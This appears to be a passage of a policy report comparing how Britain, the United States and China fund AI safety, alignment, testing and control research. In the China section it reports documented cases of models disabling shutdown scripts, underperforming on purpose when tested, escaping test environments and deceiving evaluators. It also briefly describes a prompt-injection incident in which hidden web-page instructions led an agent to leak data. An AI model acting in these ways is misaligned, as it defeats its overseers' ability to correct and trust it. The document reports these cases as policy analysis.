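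The government's division of the money supports this more ordinary explanation. The package contains £154 million for cyber defence and £165 million for biosecurity, but £40 million for dealing with AI that escapes control. According to The Straits Times, the National Cyber Security Centre has said that Britain should be prepared for an AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years, which is the closest a British agency has come to giving a date. Ministers find it easier to spend on a danger that has a date, a recent example and an agency responsible for it. Loss of control has no date or recent example, though the new unit may count as a responsible agency.

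The £120 million for the institute and the £40 million for the unit are harder to explain by cyberattacks alone. Some ministers probably think AI is becoming dangerous in new ways, and this belief probably raised the broad count. If the government spends the £160 million over three years, the broad count will rise by about £53 million a year, or roughly 60%. That is a large change for a budget that DSIT had planned to hold level until 2030.

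The narrow count didn't follow the same path. Ministers backed the Alignment Project when they still called AGI uncertain, and now, in the year they became most alarmed, the institute considers a similar programme unlikely. ARIA had committed the larger sum, for Safeguarded AI, even earlier, and didn't need ministers' approval. A government with short timelines could act this way if it had decided that university research would come too late and that testing was a better use of the money, but nobody in government seems to have given that reason. The directors' letter also counts against this explanation, since better tests don't supply the missing methods.

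The institute could spend some of the £120 million on alignment without another announcement, because HM Treasury's description of the money includes research. A quarter of it would be £30 million, more than the Alignment Project has awarded with all its partners. A breakdown of the institute's spending by purpose would show how much goes to alignment.

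## What does the United States expect from AI, and what does it fund?

Under both Joe Biden and Donald Trump, senior American officials have treated AI as a technology that could decide which country leads the world. Neither administration put much money into alignment research. The federal centre that tests advanced AI models had about $15 million in fiscal 2026, roughly a fifth of what Britain spends on its AI Security Institute. The White House wants the centre to grow, mainly by testing more models.

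### From Biden's advisers to the AI Action Plan

The plainest statement of short timelines from a Biden official came in March 2025, after the administration had left office, when Ben Buchanan told Ezra Klein in an interview that systems that could be called AGI would quite likely arrive within a couple of years, during Trump's presidency. If Buchanan's colleagues shared this view, it had little effect on the budget. In 2023 the administration set up an AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency for measurement and technical standards. Congress gave the institute up to $10 million in March 2024.

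Biden relied more on rules than on money. His executive order required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, which cost taxpayers very little. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

The Trump administration set out its view on July 23, 2025, in *Winning the AI Race: America's AI Action Plan*. *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a House Science Committee briefing paper for a hearing on the research budget, lists the plan's three pillars as innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. The plan predicts an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance all at once. That amounts to a forecast of transformative AI, but the plan gives no date.

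The plan also gave federal agencies a long list of tasks. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, points out that these are non-binding recommendations. Many also need money that only Congress can provide.

### Trump's statements and the Super Intelligence Force

Trump's remarks in the autumn of 2026 make it hard to tell what AI timeline he expects. On September 14 he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). Three weeks later, after meeting the heads of the largest American AI companies, he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026).

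Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the Super Intelligence Force. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Claire Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026). Trump said the force would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, AI companies and critical infrastructure operators, Fortune reported in *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). This gives the force a mandate to listen and advise, but leaves open what it can decide.

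The force doesn't appear to have its own budget. Clayton has influence over classified intelligence spending, so some money could reach the force without outsiders knowing. But neither of the members Carter names runs the White House budget office, which prepares the president's spending requests.

In early November Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but added that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

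All these remarks are about how dangerous AI is and what rules it needs, not when it will reach a given level. A president could expect superintelligence in 2028 and still call the fear of extinction a hoax if he thought superintelligence would be harmless. The force's name suggests that the president takes the idea of superintelligence seriously, although he may just have picked up a word that AI companies use.

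Trump's view of the danger probably matters more for alignment funding than his timeline does, as it would in Jones's model. The shift from "hoax" to "bad elements" may therefore be important, but in his reported remarks Trump was talking about regulation and did not mention research.

### The Center for AI Standards and Innovation

In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He gave it a narrower mandate, focused on national security risks and foreign AI. Unlike Britain's institute, which launched alignment grants after it was renamed, CAISI has not launched any.

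In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for CAISI:

- helping AI spread through the American economy
- shaping the international environment to favour American AI
- tracking competition with China
- supporting the secure deployment of American AI
- protecting American AI from adversaries

Only secure deployment has much to do with how a model behaves, and even that could mean mostly cybersecurity.

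CAISI's budget depends on which figure one uses:

| Figure | $ million a year | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2026 appropriation | Up to 10 | Money Congress provided |
| Fiscal 2026 working budget | About 15 | The appropriation plus part of a federal technology loan |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | 20 | Ceiling in a House bill, for 2027 to 2032 |
| President's request for fiscal 2027 | 27 | Proposal to Congress |
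| IFP's minimal centre | 26 | Outside estimate |
| IFP's fully equipped centre | 84 | Outside estimate |

Federal Budget IQ, a service that follows federal spending, quotes Congress's instruction to spend at least $55 million on AI at NIST, of which up to $10 million was for CAISI. The $10 million was a maximum, so the instruction did not guarantee the centre any of the money. The loan, which came from a government fund for modernising technology, was worth $10 million over fiscal 2025 and 2026, and IFP counts half of it towards each year.

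For 2027, NIST puts CAISI's base at $11 million and requests another $16 million. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gives the total as $28 million, probably because it includes about $1 million of routine cost adjustments. Of the $16 million increase, $11 million would pay for rapid tests of American and foreign models for dangerous capabilities, vulnerabilities and threats to national security. The other $5 million would pay for research and published evaluations, with the aim of "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values".

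The request would add 34 positions. NIST had 93 AI positions in 2026, but its budget tables don't show how many belong to CAISI. The new technical staff would earn about $144,000 to $169,000. IFP bases its estimates on $195,000 and thinks senior researchers would need more, so CAISI may struggle to fill the posts.

NIST expects the extra money to raise the number of published reports on frontier models from four to eight in 2027, and then to 12 in 2029. The number would stay at 12 through 2031, the year before the national security practitioners' median date for AGI. An agency expecting AI to improve ever faster would presumably plan for more tests each year, or for a different kind of test. But officials may fill in such targets mechanically, so the targets are only weak evidence of what NIST expects from AI.

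IFP argues that CAISI needs much more funding. Based on CAISI's tasks under the Action Plan, it estimates that the four main kinds of work (bringing in expertise, developing tests and standards, monitoring AI progress, and sharing the findings) would cost $52 million a year. Support staff, computing power, contracts and overheads bring the total to $84 million. Because the money would go to this work, even a fully funded CAISI would add almost nothing to the narrow count.

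IFP also calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year on testing AI to match Britain's spending as a share of the government budget. That figure looks too high. Britain's £60 million is a little under 0.005% of its public spending of about £1.3 trillion. The same share of roughly $7 trillion in federal spending is about $320 million, which is still 12 times what the president requested.

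### Proposed, authorised, appropriated and spent

A funding request from the president is only a proposal. Congress can authorise a programme and suggest an amount in one law, but the programme gets money only when Congress appropriates it in a separate law. The agency then has to commit the money and pay it out. The amount can shrink greatly between any two of these steps. For example, Congress authorised $18.9 billion for the National Science Foundation (NSF) in 2027, and the president requested $4.0 billion.

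Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the House Science Committee unanimously approved an authorisation bill for CAISI on June 25. The bill would write the centre into law and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation, which keeps the acronym. A commerce secretary can currently redirect the centre, as Lutnick did, and a law would limit how far future secretaries could go.

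The bill authorises $20 million a year, less than the president had requested. Jay Obernolte, its Republican sponsor, called that amount "insufficient" and offered an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much CAISI needed. He also proposed removing a cap on how many technical experts CAISI could hire, and withdrew that too. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also wanted a higher funding figure and promised to work on it.

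The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a broader draft by Obernolte and Trahan (2026), also includes CAISI. It would override many state AI laws, and tying CAISI to that could delay a fairly uncontroversial measure.

The appropriations committees have been more generous to science than the president, as these figures for the two main agencies show:

| $ billion | 2025 enacted | 2026 enacted | 2027 request | 2027 House bill | 2027 Senate draft |
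|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | 1.16 | 1.85 | 0.85 | 1.30 | 1.1 |
| NIST without projects chosen by members of Congress | 1.16 | 1.18 | 0.85 | 1.03 | Not stated |
| NSF | 9.06 | 8.75 | 3.96 | 7.0 | 8.8 |

NIST's budget rose by about 2% in 2026, not counting projects that members of Congress had picked, often for their own districts. Those projects account for nearly all of the 60% increase in its total budget.

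The House bill has a higher total and saves a programme for small manufacturers that the president wanted to close. But it gives NIST's laboratories $725 million, slightly less than the president requested and $119 million less than in 2026. For CAISI to grow under that bill, NIST would have to take money from other laboratory work.

The Senate figures come from a committee draft dated November 12. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* supports AI research at NIST and NSF in general terms. The committee Republicans' summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for NIST but no separate figure for CAISI.

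None of these bills had become law when fiscal 2027 began on October 1. The government is running on a stopgap budget until December 11, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. Under a stopgap, agencies generally continue at the previous year's rate and can't start new programmes. That gives CAISI about $2 million for the ten weeks, although the White House says it wants the centre to more than double in size. The loan was also due to run out at the end of September. Unless some of it is left, CAISI may have less to spend now than it had in the summer.

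Even money that Congress has appropriated can go unspent. In fiscal 2025, NIST had $51.0 million for AI and committed $38.2 million of it. It planned to catch up in 2026, but in June Gates and Szakal's timeline still showed that year's spending plan under review by the executive branch. Kovac (2026) reports in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* that lawmakers complained in July about nearly $1 billion in delayed NSF grants.

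### Research on control and interpretability

The best American example of public funding for safety research has already ended. In 2023 NSF launched Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a $20 million programme funded jointly with the charitable funder Open Philanthropy. That October it announced the first 11 grants, worth $10.9 million in total. The programme funded research on ways to show that systems that learn from data, such as self-driving cars, stay within safe limits. Only some of this work would belong in the narrow count, because a method that suits a car may not work for a much more capable general system.

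NSF has requested $655.2 million for AI in 2027. The House Science Committee's briefing paper gives no separate amount for safety, so the narrow count excludes this money, although individual grants surely include some alignment research. NSF's AI funding would be lower than in 2025. More importantly for university researchers, NSF estimates that only 7% of proposals for competitive awards would succeed, down from 18%. Such a low success rate would be a serious problem for slow, theoretical alignment research.

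The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research, has supported related work for years. Its GARD programme, announced in 2019, developed defences against inputs designed to fool AI systems. AI Quantified, from 2024, looks for mathematical ways to predict when an AI system will succeed or fail, and SABER, from 2025, is building a team to attack military AI and find its weaknesses. Most of this is closer to security and evaluation than to alignment, because stopping an enemy from fooling a drone's image recognition doesn't help much with a system that learned the wrong goals in training.

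The Action Plan went further than any of these programmes. It acknowledged that developers often can't explain why a model produces a particular output, and that this makes AI hard to trust in defence and other work where lives are at stake. It therefore recommended a DARPA programme, with help from CAISI and NSF, on three subjects:

- interpretability, or working out what happens inside a model
- control, or keeping a model within limits even when it can't be trusted
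- robustness, or making a model behave well when someone tries to make it fail

This is close to a programme of alignment research, though it comes from an administration that rarely uses the word "safety". It also suggests that officials who care mainly about winning might fund such research, since generals don't want weapons that behave unpredictably.

There is little public sign that the recommendation led to a programme. NIST's request for CAISI mentions neither interpretability nor control. IFP estimates that a centre with $26 million a year would lack the staff to work with DARPA on such research, or to run the hackathons the plan also proposed. CAISI would have about that much money even if Congress approved the president's request in full.

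The administration has moved faster on its own priorities. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which aims to connect federal supercomputers, laboratories and data in one AI platform for science. According to the House Science Committee, the Energy Department had agreements with 24 organisations within about a month, a list of 26 research challenges by February and a call for applications by March. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the committee doesn't oversee DARPA and some military research is secret. But a large, open programme on controlling AI would need to recruit university researchers, which would be difficult to do unnoticed.

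### Five billion dollars for AI in science

On July 22, 2026, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the House Science Committee that the government would spend $5 billion on AI in science. The money will pay for research awards, datasets and facilities. He also confirmed that total federal research funding would fall in 2027.

The $5 billion is about 185 times the $27 million requested for CAISI, but much of it may be existing research money with a new purpose, since Kovac reports that it will come from NSF, NASA and other agencies. Kovac also doesn't state how many years it covers. Separately, Trump's 2025 tax and spending law gave the Energy Department $150 million to prepare scientific data for AI, and its nuclear security agency $115 million to use AI in national security work. Together, those two items are about 26 times CAISI's appropriation for 2026.

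This money isn't mainly for making AI more capable either. A biologist who uses AI to search for new proteins isn't building AGI, though well-organised scientific data could also help companies train better models.

The Genesis Mission offers some evidence about timelines. It aims to double the productivity of American research within a decade, or about 7% growth a year. That is extremely ambitious for science policy, but it would be disappointing if AI matched human scientists in every field by 2032. Either the White House doesn't expect that, or the officials who wrote the order chose a goal that would sound achievable.

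### Has the race with China shaped the budget?

One reading is that the administration believes AI will soon decide the contest with China, and is spending to win it instead of on safety. A good deal of evidence fits this reading. NIST justifies CAISI's increase by the need for "technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors", and one of the centre's jobs is to analyse Chinese models. In NIST's budget for critical technologies, AI would gain 30%, while quantum technology and biotechnology would each lose about a third. CAISI's extra work also wouldn't delay any company, as we would expect from the race argument.

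But the language of budget documents is a poor guide to motives. In April 2026, ARI and 25 other organisations wrote to House appropriators asking for more money for NIST and CAISI (ARI, 2026). The signatories included FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which work on the dangers of advanced AI. The letter mentioned risks and called for work on interpretability, but it opened with the need to maintain "the United States' edge". People who want safety research evidently think that an argument about competition is most likely to persuade Congress, and officials at NIST may have reached the same conclusion about the White House.

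The cuts are also hard to explain as part of a race with China. NSF trains many of the country's AI researchers, and a government preparing for a long contest would want more of them. A government that expected AGI by 2028 might reasonably stop funding students who will graduate in 2031 and fund quick tests instead, but that wouldn't explain why the proposed cuts also affect quantum technology, help for small manufacturers and NSF as a whole. A simpler explanation is that the administration wants a smaller civilian research budget and has protected AI from the deepest cuts.

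The federal budget may also be a poor guide to whether the government believes it is in an AI race, because American companies pay for most of the work that makes AI more capable. The $125 billion a year that Stargate's backers pledged is 25 times the $5 billion for AI in science. A government that wants to win can let companies build faster, at almost no cost to taxpayers. Its belief in a race would then hardly affect research spending and would show instead in permits, export rules and its opposition to regulation.

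There is also little evidence that the administration anticipated the latest advances. When Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed in spring 2026 that AI could carry out large cyberattacks on its own, the White House hurriedly set up a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called in the heads of banks. IFP reports that the agency responsible for defending critical infrastructure still had no access to Mythos weeks after its release. A government planning for short timelines would have arranged this access beforehand.

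The administration has a reasonable case that its security work is safety work. AI that helps people carry out cyberattacks or make chemical and biological weapons is dangerous now, and CAISI's request puts these threats first. Common standards could also help buyers avoid unreliable systems. Some security research also overlaps with alignment. A foreign model with a hidden backdoor misbehaves when it meets a secret trigger, so it isn't doing what its user intends. Tests for such triggers might also find hidden goals that a model picked up by accident. IFP describes the design of these tests as an open research problem, so funding it would support research, not just routine checks.

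By this argument, CAISI clearly belongs in the broad count, but its work leaves a large gap. If CAISI finds that a model deceives its users, the company still has to fix it, and perhaps nobody knows how. NIST also doesn't list loss of control among the threats in its request. The administration recognised the problem in its own Action Plan, which called for research into interpretability and control.

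The executive branch's beliefs may have had little effect on funding so far. Congress gave the AI Safety Institute up to $10 million for fiscal 2024, when the president's advisers worried about AGI, and gave CAISI up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, when the president wanted to remove barriers to AI. Two budgets are too few to prove anything, but the identical ceilings suggest that Congress reused the earlier figure. Obernolte's amendment shows that lawmakers have begun to question that figure, and they have also created the Pentagon committee that must study the path to AGI.

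Officials prepared the fiscal 2027 request before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 came out, so it can't reflect the events of 2026. The 2028 request will be the first since those releases and the creation of the Super Intelligence Force. IFP wants it to include about $84 million for CAISI. An increase of that size would show that the White House now takes testing more seriously. But fear of Chinese models or cyberattacks alone could justify the testing, so money set aside for interpretability and control research would be stronger evidence that the White House is worried about AI it can't control.

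## What does China expect from AI, and what does it fund?

China's government has set dates for leading the world in AI and for spreading it through the economy, but it hasn't said when it expects AGI. Official writers now discuss AI that improves itself and escapes human control. Chinese researchers publish far more on AI safety than they did two years ago, but there is no reliable figure for how much the state pays them.

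### Reading beliefs from official documents

Chinese leaders don't face the kind of questions British peers put to ministers, so outsiders infer their beliefs from official documents. The rank of the issuing body matters most. The Politburo, about two dozen people at the top of the Communist Party, sets priorities that everyone below it must follow. The State Council, China's cabinet, turns those priorities into plans with targets for ministries and cities. A standards committee or a Party journal can explore ideas more freely, but it can't make anyone fund them.

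Changes in official wording are another clue to what China expects from AI. At a Politburo study session in April 2025, Xi Jinping called for technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response to keep AI safe, reliable and controllable. In September 2026, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (TC260, 2026), from the national committee for cybersecurity standards, listed the same measures but described the aim as keeping AI under human control at all times. Xi said nearly the same in Washington later that month, according to *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026). "Controllable" can describe any well-made product, while the newer wording is about whether humans or AI are in charge.

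When Chinese agencies repeat a phrase, that shows it has official approval, but not that they reached the same conclusion independently. TC260 opens its preface with a sentence from Xi's speech at the World AI Conference in July 2026, without quotation marks. If 50 agencies copied that sentence, the copies would together count as one piece of evidence about Xi's view.

| Date | Document or event | Who was behind it | Message about AI's future |
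|---|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | AI development plan | State Council | China leads the world in AI by 2030 |
| April 2025 | Study session on AI | Politburo | AI brings unprecedented opportunities and risks |
| August 2025 | "AI Plus" policy | State Council | AI devices and agents reach over 90% adoption by 2030 |
| September 2026 | AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | Standards committee, guided by the internet regulator | AI is starting to improve itself |
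| November 2026 | Essay in *Qiushi* | Party theory journal | An intelligence explosion could threaten human survival |

The most alarming messages come from the two bodies in the table that don't set national spending priorities. These messages are also the most recent, so leaders may still adopt them.

### The dates in China's plans

The often-quoted 2030 goal comes from the 2017 plan, which called for China to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by then, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan a year. The goal is about China's position relative to other countries, so China could reach it without AGI, or miss it because an American company built AGI first.

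Under its AI Plus policy, the State Council wants AI devices and agents to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. It wants China to have entered a new stage of "intelligent economy and intelligent society" by 2035. The five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 continues this push to use AI across industry, science and public services.

These dates describe how widely people will use AI, not how capable it will be. A planner who expected something like the British Take-Off scenario by 2029 would probably not schedule the intelligent economy for as late as 2035. But China's planners could have fitted an ordinary adoption curve to the usual five-year planning dates.

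At the April 2025 Politburo study session, most of Xi's practical instructions were also about chips, software, skilled workers and industrial applications. He did tell the Politburo that AI brought risks China had never met before. *如何牢牢掌握AI治理主动权*, a newspaper commentary on AI governance by Zhang Xin (张欣), quotes that line as the basis for policy. Zhang's own list of risks ranges from biased algorithms and lost jobs to technology that escapes control.

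### The *Qiushi* essay on an intelligence explosion

On November 16, 2026, *Qiushi*, the Party's main theory journal, published a much starker warning. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance"), Qing Yuan (青原, 2026) wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing also warned that during an intelligence explosion, AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect, and might even threaten human survival.

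Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. In *Trump on superintelligence*, Jacques Thibodeau (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports this reading and a more sceptical one, that the essay may express the journal's own view and not a change in policy. Some Chinese readers also understand *zhineng baofa* (智能爆发), the term for "intelligence explosion", as a looser "intelligence burst", which could mean a period of rapid progress without AI systems designing ever better successors.

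Sheehan's claim is about language, so it can be right even if policy hasn't changed. The passage goes on to warn of AI with its own goals and of a threat to human survival. Those warnings are hard to read as a comment on a busy year in the technology industry, so the exact translation matters less.

The warning is a single sentence in an otherwise much calmer essay, and it comes after longer passages on deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. Qing Yuan wants faster development and open sharing of tools to detect risks, trace software flaws and spot deepfakes. The essay also calls for "trustworthy AI" technology, which could include alignment research, but doesn't propose a research budget. Qing Yuan advises starting international cooperation with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings and disaster relief, because rival blocs are unlikely to reach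 a full agreement soon. This may be good diplomacy, but it would be a very slow response to an intelligence explosion in the next few years.

*Qiushi*'s website (求是网) repeated the warning word for word on November 27 in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), and published the remedies separately in *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026). The editors evidently stood by the warning, but they were promoting their own outlet's article. The same sentence in a Politburo statement or a speech by Xi would be much better evidence that the leadership shares the concern.

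The essay also doesn't call for slowing AI down. Lee reports that in September, China's foreign ministry had dismissed an American proposal to do so as "fearmongering", and state media called it a "Cold War playbook". A government can consistently accept that AI is dangerous and reject a pause that would leave its rival ahead.

### Does the leadership expect AGI soon?

*How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) reports that several AI experts insisted for years that China wasn't "AGI-pilled", or convinced that AGI was coming. There was some evidence against this view as early as April 2023, when the Politburo called for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能), the standard Chinese term for AGI. But the term can also mean general-purpose AI such as a chatbot, and the Politburo didn't define it, so the statement proves little about timelines.

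The preface to TC260's latest safety framework is better evidence. TC260 writes that AI models have begun to optimise themselves and improve recursively, and that people should watch whether the speed and direction of progress will exceed their ability to foresee and control it. According to Xinhua (新华网), in *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the drafters included two research and technical centres linked to the internet regulator, along with companies and research institutes. So people close to the government, not only outside scientists, take recursive self-improvement seriously.

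Chinese companies are bolder. Thibodeau reports that Zhipu, a leading model developer, wants its next model to train itself fully, and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". To Thibodeau, these companies seem to have started expecting AGI but not superintelligence. If officials think the same, they could expect human-level AI within a few years and still see it mainly as a very useful worker.

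The AI Plus targets suggest that China expects AI to spread steadily. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) also found that China increasingly treated AI as a source of economic growth after DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model in January 2025. Even in a document about safety, TC260 calls innovation and development the "first priority".

The closest thing to an official Chinese probability also supports this view. According to *AI Safety in China #24*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of AGI but ranked it as a medium-to-low priority for governance because it considered this unlikely in the near term. That ranking came before the rapid advances of 2026. By September, China's internet regulator was warning about loss of control, according to headlines in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*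 archive, so official opinion may have shifted since.

Many of the agents that worry Chinese officials are already in use. In March 2026, the national cybersecurity response team warned that hidden instructions on web pages could trick OpenClaw, a popular AI agent, into leaking data. The Ministry of State Security then published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual" about the agent. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that the manual drew more than a million views on the social network RedNote. As in Britain, such incidents can lead officials to act regardless of what they expect from AGI.

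Some Chinese scholars doubt that AI is spreading well. According to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), Jiang Yuhao argues that AI's productivity gains, especially in America, have stayed largely within the technology sector. An official who agreed would see AGI as a distraction from the urgent problem of getting factories and hospitals to use AI.

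AI Plus is still only weak evidence that China's leadership expects long timelines. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how China's developers have to work around a shortage of computing power. A country that can't easily buy the best chips has good reason to make the most of cheaper models, no matter when it expects AGI. The leadership seems to plan for AI to spread steadily while treating an intelligence explosion as a real possibility. Its plans would probably look much the same whether it put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 10% or 40%.

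### Confidence that the state can stay in control

Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Lily Kuo suggests in The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) that Beijing could respond to a rogue AI by switching it off, shutting down the internet and arresting those responsible. Jones's model implies that a government confident that it can control AI has little reason to fund alignment research, however soon it expects AGI.

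This confidence is partly justified. The Chinese state can order a company to withdraw a model overnight, which would be much harder for an American president. But this power only helps if officials notice the problem in time and the model runs on computers they can reach. TC260 itself describes models that disabled a shutdown script, performed worse on purpose when they detected a test, or broke out of a test environment into real systems. It also notes that developers of open models can't update every copy, and many of China's best models are open.

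Beijing may also fear that people will use AI to tear society apart, which Catherine Thorbecke argues is the more immediate danger in *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (The Straits Times, 2026). A government with that fear would fund content controls, surveillance and cyber defence before research on how models acquire goals.

### Who works on AI safety, and who pays

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), China's counterpart to the British and American institutes, doesn't seem to fund research. It began in February 2025 and describes itself as the equivalent of foreign AI safety institutes, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Its Chinese name, which means "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", puts development first and describes the organisation more accurately. It brings together existing universities, laboratories and think tanks, which do the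 research themselves. Its main jobs are coordination and representing China abroad. In July 2025 it hosted the World AI Conference's first plenary session on safety, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the event.

Shanghai AI Laboratory does much more of the research. The Shanghai city government helped set it up in 2020 and funds it. The laboratory develops its own models and has a centre for safe and trustworthy AI. Its director, Zhou Bowen, argues that safety should improve at the same rate as capability, which he pictures as a line at 45 degrees. Following that principle might not mean spending a large share of the budget on alignment and testing, because equal progress doesn't require equal spending and the same experiment can serve both safety and capability.

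The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, led by the computer scientist Zeng Yi, studies and tests AI models. City support for both institutions belongs in the broad count only where it pays for work on advanced AI risks. The narrow count would require a further breakdown by project.

The central government is most visibly active in setting standards. TC260 has issued a safety framework every September since 2024. The second, in 2025, added wider effects on employment and ethics, and basic principles for trustworthy AI. The third focuses on agents, now that AI carries out tasks as well as answering questions. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, gave this account in a state television interview that 华侨网 published as *人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). The framework isn't binding, but Wen expects regulators to use it as a yardstick when supervising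 companies.

The third framework shows a good technical understanding of alignment. TC260 lists insufficient alignment during training as a reason models may fail to absorb safety rules. It also warns that a model pursuing a goal may acquire access and resources without permission, deceive its evaluators or hide what it can do. However, naming these problems costs almost nothing and doesn't fund research into solving them.

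A separate report on agents shows how the committee sets priorities. According to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, the report proposes eight new standards, six of them for the next one or two years, and deals mainly with near-term problems such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools. It also covers limits on autonomy and ways for people to intervene, which would help if people lost control of an agent. This work is useful, but most of it is closer to cybersecurity than to alignment.

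The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, tests AI models. *AI Safety in China #26* reports that the academy added frontier risks to its safety benchmark in February 2026. Companies register to take its assessments, according to *ChinAI #351*, a newsletter of translations by Jeff Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University. The academy's testing for frontier risks belongs in the broad count.

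The National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, promised in November 2026 to set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. These standards could matter a great deal if they require developers to test models during training, not just before release. But they won't fund research unless they come with a budget, and companies would bear most of the cost of compliance.

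### One word for "safety" and "security"

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". The cover of the latest framework translates it as "security" in the name of the issuing body, a committee on cybersecurity, and as "safety" in the title of the AI safety framework itself. In *ChinAI #343*, Ding uses "Safety/Security" when translating the title of one official report.

In English, "safety" often refers to protection from accidents and "security" to protection from attackers. A Chinese programme for AI *anquan* can cover both. TC260's list of *anquan* risks includes deceptive models, stolen personal data, illegal content and foreign export controls that cut off China's supply of chips. A ministry could therefore spend its entire "AI safety" budget on replacing American chips.

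"Controllable" is also ambiguous. Officials use *kekong* (可控) for AI that people can control, but the common phrase *zizhu kekong* (自主可控) means technology that doesn't depend on foreign suppliers. Xi used the word in both senses at the April 2025 study session. A search for grants on "controllable AI" would return projects on human oversight mixed with projects on domestic software.

Political control makes the meaning of "alignment" ambiguous in China. Political requirements have become part of the country's technical standards for generative AI, according to research cited in Human Rights in China's *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026). The China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that parts of the state's approach to AI safety are fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies.

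Suppose a university receives a grant for "value alignment of large models". One team might use it to stop a model from lying about its own actions, while another might use it to train a model not to criticise the Party. Both could use the same technique, in which people or other models rate answers and training makes the preferred ones more likely. Both projects also fit the usual definition of alignment, since each model would do what its developer intends. Only the first would add much to our knowledge of how to keep powerful AI under control, but a reader couldn't tell from the grant's title which project it funded.

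This ambiguity can distort a count of China's alignment funding in either direction. Including every *anquan* programme would greatly overstate that funding. A count limited to programmes that use the word "alignment" would include some censorship and miss useful work under headings such as interpretability or trustworthy AI.

### Published research is growing, but the funding is unclear

The best available figures count papers rather than funding. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted an average of nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on frontier AI safety over six months, and identified 11 key research groups that wrote a substantial portion of them. The count had reached around 36 papers in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). By then there were 28 key groups,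 20 of them at universities, and Shanghai AI Laboratory had co-authored about one paper in ten.

Output therefore rose nearly fourfold in about two years. A change this large is unlikely to be noise, but the true trend may be somewhat weaker or stronger, because the first figure is an average, the other two are single months, and papers tend to bunch around conference deadlines.

Multiplying the number of papers by a typical cost would give little better than a guess. One paper might need only a doctoral student and a small computing budget, while another might need a team and months of training runs. Many papers also have several funders. For example, a university pays the professor, a state grant pays the student, and a company provides the model and computing power. Frontier AI safety also includes evaluation, so even a perfect cost per paper would give a figure closer to the broad count,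 with private money included.

Private donors probably pay for only a small part of this work. According to EconoTimes, the writer Nick Corvino said independent Chinese safety researchers have "basically no money". Donations to Chinese charities for scientific research came to 14.6 billion yuan in 2023, but the figures don't show how much went to AI safety. A foreign charity must register an office in China or work through a Chinese partner, and money for temporary projects must pass through the partner's bank account. These rules make it hard to copy Britain's Alignment Project, which has many foreign partners. They also push researchers towards universities and state laboratories, where any support is more likely to be public.

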